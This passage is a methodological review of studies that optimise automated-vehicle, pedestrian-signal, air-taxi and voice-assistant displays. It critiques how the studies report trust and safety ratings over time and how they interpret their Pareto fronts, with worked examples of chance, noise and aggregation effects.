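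The difference in timing could also be due to chance. Colley and colleagues tested how each rating changed, but not whether perceived safety and trust changed differently. Their test of the day-two gain implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, or 3.5% of the scale, for a one-day change in perceived safety. On day three, trust rose by about three percentage points more than perceived safety, a difference that chance could easily produce.

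A ceiling effect may also have kept perceived safety from rising on day three, although the averages alone do not suggest this. On day two, perceived safety averaged 2.0, which is 17% of the scale below the maximum, while trust was only 13% below. However, an average of 2.0 could come from four people at +0.5 and six at +3, who could not have gone any higher on day three.

Cognitive load, usefulness, satisfaction and visual appeal each depend on a single question, so one careless answer affects them more than it affects the other ratings. Their patterns over three days are therefore less certain.

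Dropout may also have affected the results. The analysis of the daily ratings included only the 74 participants with complete records for all three days. They are almost certainly a subset of the 117 participants in the one-day experiment, because day one used that experiment's procedure and results. Colley and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 43.

The people who returned after the first day gave unusually positive ratings, as would be expected if those who disliked the car were less likely to come back. On day one, the continuing group averaged 1.4 for perceived safety and 4.3 for trust, while the highest group averages in the one-day experiment were 1.32 and 3.95. The continuing group's averages were higher even though it included people who had seen the expert design or their own design, the two kinds of display that had made people feel least safe. Differences in which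 ratings the two analyses used may explain part of the gap.

Finally, the researchers lack complete records of the settings some participants saw each day. If the software changed displays a lot on day two and very little on day three, perceived safety could have levelled off for that reason. Colley and colleagues therefore treat their analysis of how the designs changed as preliminary.

### Three days with a display that did not adapt

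*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated use without an optimiser. Fifty people in the United States watched six eight-minute filmed rides through Ulm, one each morning and one each evening for three days. The evening ride reversed the morning's route, like a commute.

The display used the detection colours and pedestrian symbols from the 2022 Ulm study. Real recognition software again generated both, and they included its mistakes. These mistakes never affected the driving because the researchers added the graphics after filming.

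Perceived safety rose from 0.94 on day one to 1.60 on day three (p = 0.002), a gain of 11% of the scale. Trust rose from 3.43 on day one to 3.78 on day two and 3.92 on day three, gains of 9% and 3.5% of the scale. Predictability rose by 5.5% of its scale. Usefulness, satisfaction and mental workload did not change reliably.

These results make it hard to say how each rating typically changes over time. Trust rose mostly on day two in this study, but evenly across the days in the 2026 study. Perceived safety rose in this study even though the display never adapted, but stayed flat in the frozen group. Usefulness held steady in this study but fell in the frozen group.

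The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Most of the 2026 participants had probably taken 10 or more short rides before the day-one rating, so they may already have been used to the car. The 2025 participants started with lower ratings, which left more room to improve. They also saw a new film each time, with different traffic and recognition errors, which may have kept the display more interesting.

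The 2025 study had no group without graphics, so the gains could have come from watching a car drive for 48 minutes without an accident. Everyone also saw the films in the same order, and the last ones may have been calmer. Jansen and colleagues still suggest that repeated exposure to displays of uncertainty builds trust and brings people's expectations closer to what the car can do.

The ratings cannot confirm the second suggestion. The recognition software did not improve over the three days, so people may have become less wary than they should have been. Ten of the 25 people who wrote comments gave mistakes or unstable symbols as a reason for doubt. One noticed that a statue "was indicated as a person".

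### How long the changes might last

Research on simpler driving assistance suggests that three days is too short to see where ratings settle. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers made ten drives over two months using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead. Their trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours of driving. The rides in the 2026 study totalled less than 20 minutes per person.

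Both ratings followed the power law of learning, in which each session adds less than the one before. In a simple version, the distance from the final level is inversely proportional to the number of sessions. Half of the initial distance remains at the second session and a third at the third, so the first gain is three times as large as the second. In the 2025 study, trust rose by 0.35 points and then by 0.14, a ratio of 2.5. Such early gains can result from ordinary learning and need not disappear as novelty effects do.

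Larsson and Varhelyi (2012) reviewed research on driver assistance in *Long-term effects of advanced driver assistance systems* and found some indications that effects are larger at the start of a study and then settle at a lower level. The frozen group's fall in usefulness fits this pattern, although two later rides are too few to show where it would have stopped.

Labels such as "long-term" don't reliably show whether a study lasted long enough. Jansen and colleagues cite a review of 96 studies of drivers and vehicles, which found that researchers had used the term for as few as two sessions. In a note published by the Technical University of Munich, an author of the review calls some uses of the term misleading.

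### Choosing a display after one ride

A designer who relied on day-one ratings would have overestimated how useful people would find a fixed display and underestimated how safe they would feel after a display had adapted again. The estimated one-point fall in the frozen group is larger than any difference in acceptance between the groups with a display in the one-day experiment, where the averages ranged from 4.63 to 5.31.

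Because ratings change over several days, a designer who relies on scores from the first ride can reject a design that would later be on the Pareto front. Suppose that after one ride, a display with many graphics scores 1.5 for perceived safety and 5.8 for usefulness, while a simpler display scores 1.3 and 5.3. The busier display dominates because it scores higher on both. If its usefulness falls to 4.8 over a week while the other scores stay the same, neither display dominates, and both belong on the Pareto front.

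To avoid rejecting a display too early, a designer could keep those on the Pareto front after day one and those that score nearly as well, then have a separate group use each one for at least five sessions. Including a group without a display would show how much of any change comes from getting used to the car.

After a single ride, reminders of the car's limits can also seem unnecessary because people have just read about them in the instructions. Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers tended to forget limits they had not experienced, even while their trust stayed high, and recommend periodic reminders. After months of dry weather, a passenger may forget that the car performs poorly in snow.

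## Reading published Pareto fronts: pedestrian signals, air taxis and a voice assistant

A Pareto front is useful to a designer if it shows how much of one rating people give up to gain some of another. Jansen and colleagues did not graph the fronts from OptiCarVis. Three other studies by overlapping teams in Ulm and London used the same kind of search, which uses a person's earlier ratings to pick each new design. All three describe the settings of the designs on the front, but none reports the ratings in a way that shows what a person would lose by switching between those designs.

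### Signals from the car to pedestrians

In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), Colley, Jansen and colleagues asked 37 people to cross a virtual two-lane road 20 times. Each time, an automated car in the near lane stopped for them, lit up its front and said "Stopping". Nine settings controlled the light's red, green and blue values, its opacity, flashing rate, width, height and vertical position, and the loudness of the voice.

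After each crossing, participants rated perceived safety, trust, predictability, usefulness, satisfaction, visual appeal and mental demand. The researchers merged usefulness and satisfaction into acceptance and added the time people took to start crossing, so the search had seven goals. No participant gave perfect scores on every rating in any round, whereas 12 did in OptiCarVis.

The researchers computed a separate front for each person. Together, these fronts contained 76 designs from the 17 women and 90 from the 19 men. Most designs had a loud voice and a large, bright light that flashed about three times a second. None had the voice below half its maximum loudness. Colours close to cyan appeared on many fronts, and the researchers recommend cyan as a starting point.

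Their table of settings supports the flashing rate better than the colour. The middle half of the flashing rates lay between about 2.8 and 3.8 Hz for both women and men. Pure cyan contains no red, but at least three-quarters of the designs had a red value of 0.62 or more out of 1, with similarly high green and blue values. Together these make a pale colour, closer to white than to the strong cyan in the article's illustrations.

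Some of the agreement between people may also come from everyone rating the same five designs first. Of the 37 participants, 34 had at least one of these designs on their front, so their fronts would share some settings even if the rest of the search had found something different for each person.

The article does not give the full range of most settings. One illustration is presented as showing the lowest, average and highest values on the front, but its "lowest" vertical position (0.606) is above the lower quartile in the table (0.58), so it cannot be the minimum. For each setting, the "lowest" and "highest" values are equally far from the average, so they probably mark one standard deviation either side of it.

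The researchers report only averages and standard deviations for the ratings, so readers can't identify trade-offs from them. Perceived safety and crossing time came closest to being separate goals, with no correlation across all the rounds. On the Pareto fronts, women felt less safe than men (1.53 against 2.10) but started crossing sooner (10.2 seconds against 11.4). Both differences could be due to chance if each person counts only once (p ≈ 0.2 and 0.3).

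Crossing time is also a doubtful goal. The search treated an earlier start as better, although human-driven cars in the far lane did not stop. A signal that hurried people into the road could therefore have scored well. The researchers recorded collisions but did not include them among the goals.

### Air taxis with and without motion

In *Fly Away*, Meinhardt, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used the six OptiCarVis goals to adjust 12 settings of a display in a simulated air taxi over New York. Forty people wore virtual-reality headsets and took up to 30 flights of 30 seconds each. Half of them sat in a chair that tilted and turned with the aircraft. The Pareto fronts contained 48 designs from the 20 people whose chair moved and 42 from the other 20.

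In both groups, a typical design on the front showed a long, faint line along the air taxi's own path and much shorter lines for other aircraft. In the group with motion, the arrows on other aircraft's paths were smaller, and more designs had boxes around those aircraft.

The researchers conclude that the best display without motion would omit the boxes, because the setting for them averaged 0.45 and they appeared only at 0.5 or above. But the upper quartile was 0.63, so at least a quarter of the designs on these fronts had boxes. A designer cannot tell from the average whether a particular passenger would want them.

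They also argue that every element was necessary to some extent because no setting came close to zero. This is weak evidence, since settings picked at random would average 0.5. For the length of the path on the map, the middle half of the values without motion ran from 0.25 to 0.98, a wider spread than the 0.25 to 0.75 expected from random choice.

The next table shows the average ratings on the fronts in both studies, with standard deviations in brackets.

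| Rating | Pedestrian signals, women | Pedestrian signals, men | Air taxi, no motion | Air taxi, motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, −3 to +3 | 1.53 (1.50) | 2.10 (1.14) | 1.64 (0.84) | 1.15 (0.95) |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 4.03 (1.05) | 3.81 (1.12) | 4.14 (0.73) | 3.21 (1.02) |
| Predictability, 1 to 5 | 3.56 (0.88) | 3.30 (0.86) | 3.85 (0.73) | 3.12 (1.11) |
| Acceptance, 1 to 7 | 5.98 (1.00) | 5.93 (1.25) | 4.77 (1.53) | 3.65 (1.36) |
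| Visual appeal, 1 to 7 | 6.09 (0.84) | 5.92 (1.27) | 4.79 (1.39) | 3.77 (1.43) |
| Mental demand, 1 to 20 | 7.18 (2.65) | 7.43 (2.08) | 5.07 (3.49) | 4.92 (2.01) |

People in the moving chair rated trust 0.93 points lower (23% of its scale) and perceived safety 0.49 points lower (8% of its scale). Counting each person once gives p-values of about 0.002 for trust and 0.09 for perceived safety. Motion may therefore affect trust more, but the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed.

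This is a difference between two groups of people, not between two displays on one person's front. Like the pedestrian study, the article gives no ranges for the ratings and does not show which ratings belong to the same design, so it does not demonstrate a trade-off. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that each participant has a separate front and that combining the fronts into one interface is difficult. They illustrate two participants' designs instead.

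### A voice assistant that changes the route

*ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied drivers rather than passengers. Nineteen people steered a virtual car towards a coffee shop that had no parking, and a voice assistant helped them find a car park. In one block of 15 drives, the optimiser adjusted the dashboard lighting, the loudness of an alert, the transparency of a symbol and the assistant's level of autonomy. At the lowest of five levels, the assistant only announced the destination. At the highest, it had already changed the route. In another block of 13 drives, autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on a personality questionnaire.

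The study's three goals were low mental demand, high predictability and high usefulness. It did not measure trust or perceived safety, and usefulness covers only part of acceptance, so its Pareto fronts cannot show whether perceived safety, trust and acceptance conflict.

Of the 532 designs that participants rated, 214 were on the front. Those 214 had no setting in common. Lighting and level of autonomy ranged from 0 to 1, and loudness and transparency from 0.1 to 1. In the block with fixed autonomy, the standard deviations of the other three settings were between 0.31 and 0.34, slightly above the 0.29 expected from random numbers.

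Susak and colleagues point out that the average level of autonomy on the front matched participants' average personality score. This does not show that personality predicts preference, because the averages could match even if the people with the highest scores preferred the least autonomous assistant. To test for a link, the researchers would need to compare each person's score with their own front.

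The article plots the front's ratings in three dimensions but gives no averages or ranges for them. No two goals conflicted in the combined results. Predictability and usefulness tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.47), and usefulness tended to be higher when mental demand was lower (−0.32). Mental demand and predictability had no reliable correlation on the front, although the discussion section describes a strong one.

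Four participants told the researchers that they had concentrated on the voice and alert and missed changes in the visual cues. For them, drives that differed only in the lighting or the symbol were effectively repeats of the same design. If one of these participants rated one repeat slightly more predictable and the other slightly more useful, both could be on the Pareto front even though the participant had noticed no difference.

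### Why positive correlations do not rule out a trade-off

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude from positive correlations that their six goals do not conflict, and Colley and colleagues infer that some of the pedestrian goals hardly conflict. These correlations combine ratings from different people, so they cannot show whether the goals conflict for any one person.

Suppose one person's front has only two goals, perceived safety and trust, and contains two designs with different ratings. The design with higher perceived safety must have lower trust, because otherwise it would dominate the other. The two goals are therefore always negatively correlated on that person's front. Combining the fronts of generous and cautious raters can still produce a positive correlation, as in the earlier example of two people and two displays.

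With six goals, some pairs of goals can favor the same designs even within one person's ratings. But if two designs on that person's Pareto front are rated differently, each must be better than the other on at least one goal. When a front has several such designs, the remaining questions are which goals conflict, by how much, and whether the differences are larger than chance.

The air-taxi correlations probably describe all of the roughly 1,200 flights rather than just the 90 designs on the fronts. Meinhardt and colleagues report that every correlation was statistically significant, including one of only 0.08 between mental demand and acceptance. A correlation that small needs about 600 ratings to reach significance.

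The pedestrian study reports separate correlations for the fronts. Trust and predictability correlated at 0.54 on the fronts, compared with 0.65 over all rounds, and trust and perceived safety correlated at 0.43 on the fronts. All the correlations were weaker on the fronts, but none changed direction. Some weakening is expected even if the goals don't conflict, because leaving out the designs that people rated poorly on every goal removes much of the agreement between goals.

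Both teams suggest simplifying future searches by keeping only one goal from each strongly correlated pair, such as trust and predictability. Meinhardt and colleagues would also make perceived safety a supplementary goal. Before dropping any goal, researchers should subtract each person's average from their ratings and recalculate the correlations. Otherwise, two goals might appear correlated because some people rate everything highly, and researchers might drop one that distinguishes between designs.

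### How many designs reach the front by chance

Random ratings also produce a front, and a large one if there are many goals. Suppose *n* designs get random ratings on *m* goals, with no ties and with each goal rated independently of the others. Let *E*(*n*, *m*) be the average number of designs on the front. With one goal, only the best design is on the front, so *E*(*n*, 1) = 1.

To find the number for more goals, rank the designs from best to worst on the last goal. Only designs ranked higher can dominate the one in place *k*, so it is on the front if none of them beats it on all the other *m* − 1 goals. Among the top *k* designs, an average of *E*(*k*, *m* − 1) are undominated on those other goals. Each of the *k* designs is equally likely to be one of them, so the design in place *k* has a probability of *E*(*k*, *m* − 1) / *k*. Adding up these probabilities gives

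*E*(*n*, *m*) = *E*(1, *m* − 1)/1 + *E*(2, *m* − 1)/2 + … + *E*(*n*, *m* − 1)/*n*.

If 15 designs had random, independent scores on two goals, an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15, or about 3.3, would be on the Pareto front. The average rises to 6.3 with three goals and 12.8 with six. With eight goals, an average of fewer than one design would be left off the front.

The front grows so quickly because a design has to be better on every goal to dominate another. For two random designs, the chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two goals but only 1 in 32 with six.

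Xiao and Li (2020) use this formula for database searches in *Sampling-Based Approximate Skyline Calculation on Big Data*, where the front is called a skyline. In *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009) calculate that with ten goals, 94 out of 100 random designs would be on the front. Ilienko and Jin (2026) note in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that if the goals are independent and there are no ties, it doesn't matter how ratings are spread along each scale, because dominance depends only on the order of the designs.

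The table compares the published fronts with those expected from random ratings.

| Study | Designs rated per person | Goals | Average on each person's front | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian signals | 20 | 7 | 4.6 | 17.9 |
| Air taxi, motion | Up to 30 | 6 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Air taxi, no motion | Up to 30 | 6 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
| *ProVoice* | 15 and 13 | 3 | 11.3 | 12.1 |

(The chance figure for air taxis assumes all 30 flights. The one for *ProVoice* assumes that each person had a separate front for each block of drives. With one front for all 28 drives, it would be 8.5.)

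The small fronts in the first two studies are better evidence of agreement between goals than the correlations, because the researchers compared each person's designs only with one another. The search had seven goals, but a front of 4.6 out of 20 designs is between the sizes expected for two and three independent goals. The air-taxi fronts are smaller than the 4.0 designs expected for two independent goals. Most people's ratings on the different goals seem to have risen and fallen together in these studies.

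The search may not be the only cause of this agreement. If people became more comfortable with every round, their last ratings would be better than their first on most goals, and the front would be small whichever designs they saw. In the pedestrian study, perceived safety rose over the rounds while mental demand fell, and the researchers think repeated exposure probably contributed to the rise.

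The *ProVoice* front has about as many designs as random ratings would produce, so its size is not evidence that drivers faced real trade-offs. This does not mean that the drivers answered at random, since predictability and usefulness had a correlation of 0.7 over all the drives.

### How agreement, ties and noise change the front

When goals are correlated, a design that does well on one is likely to do well on the others and dominate its rivals, so fronts are smaller, as *K-Dominant Skyline Join Queries* (2017) reports. If six ratings were three pairs of identical ratings, the expected size of the front for 15 designs would fall from 12.8 designs to 6.3. According to *Aggregate Skyline Join Queries* (2012), the front contains only one design when goals are perfectly correlated and all of them when goals are perfectly opposed.

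Even partial conflict between goals makes the front much larger. With 100 designs and six independent goals, the formula gives an average front of about 59 designs. In a model by Chen and colleagues in which high values on some goals leave less room for high values on others, the average is about 95.

Tied ratings can make the front smaller or larger. Suppose a person would rate one display 4.1 for trust and 3.9 for usefulness, and another 4.4 and 3.2. Neither dominates the other. If the questionnaire allows only whole numbers, the ratings become (4, 4) and (4, 3), and the first display dominates. Xiao and Li describe how such coarse values create dominance. But if both displays receive the same ratings on every goal, neither dominates and both stay on the front. A person who gives nearly everything the same score may therefore have a very small front or a very large one.

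Random variation in ratings, or noise, usually makes the front larger. For example, display A might be better than display B on all six goals but, because of noise, get the higher rating on each goal only 80% of the time. If the noise in each rating is independent, A gets the higher rating on all six goals only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). About 74% of the time, each display rates higher on at least one goal, so the pair looks like a trade-off. With only two goals, this would happen 32% of the time. Noise that affects all ratings equally, such as a good mood, is less of a problem for this comparison because it does not favor one display on some goals and the other display on the rest.

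Noise also inflates the ratings on a front, as it probably did in OptiCarVis. Suppose a person trusts 20 displays equally, but their ratings include noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest rating will be about 0.9 points above the display's true value on average, and that display will be on the front. If the person rates it again, the score will probably fall, even though their opinion hasn't changed.

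### Trade-offs that come from combining people

Computing one Pareto front for everyone can create a conflict between goals that no individual experiences. In this invented example, two people each rate displays P and Q.

| Invented ratings | Perceived safety, −3 to +3 | Trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, display P | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Person 1, display Q | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Person 2, display P | 0.5 | 4.0 |
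| Person 2, display Q | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Average, display P | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Average, display Q | 1.75 | 3.5 |

Person 1 feels safer and trusts the car more with display P, while Person 2 does with display Q. Each person's Pareto front has only one display, which they can choose without giving up perceived safety or trust.

The averages, however, suggest that Q is better for perceived safety and P for trust. A single front for all four individual ratings also contains one rating of P (2.5, 3.5) and one of Q (1.5, 4.5), so a passenger again appears to have to choose between feeling safe and trusting the car. But on this front P appears better for perceived safety and Q for trust, the reverse of what the averages suggest.

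A carmaker that had to install the same display for everyone would face a conflict between the two passengers, not within either passenger's own goals. It could resolve that conflict by letting each passenger choose a display. If each passenger's own front had contained a conflict between goals, this choice would have helped less, because even the best display for that person would have given up some of one goal to gain on another.

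Averaging settings causes a similar problem. If one pedestrian wants a quiet voice with a large light and another wants a loud voice with a small light, the average is a medium-volume voice with a medium-sized light, which neither may like. The average settings on the pedestrian fronts may be a reasonable starting point for a search, but the researchers did not test them together as a design.

### Checking a front before using it

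Readers can first check whether participants rated some designs more than once, because repeated ratings show how much scores vary by chance. If, for example, the noise in a trust rating has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between two designs, each rated once, has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, more than a quarter of the range of a five-point scale. Rating each design four times would halve the margin, provided the person's opinion stayed the same.

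A published front should also show its uncertainty. Researchers could draw 1,000 possible sets of ratings from the search's statistical model, work out the front for each set and report how many of those fronts include each design. A designer could rely much more on a design that appears on 900 fronts than on one that appears on 300.

Plotting two goals against each other for each person would show how many people had a conflict between the goals that was larger than the noise. The OptiCarVis article also lacks such plots. Colley et al. and Susak et al. have released their data, so other researchers could draw them for the pedestrian signals and the voice assistant.

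Susak and colleagues suggest adding rounds with random designs as a control and repeating the whole search with the same people. If a person's second search ends with very different settings but similar ratings, the settings on the first front were probably not important to that person.

Finally, researchers can retest selected designs on a new group or on another day. For one person, they might choose the display rated highest for perceived safety and the one rated highest for trust, then ask for new ratings of both. If the conflict is real, each display should again score higher than the other on the goal it was chosen for. The original ratings should not count, because researchers used them to choose the displays. A study in which everyone rates both displays would need about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.
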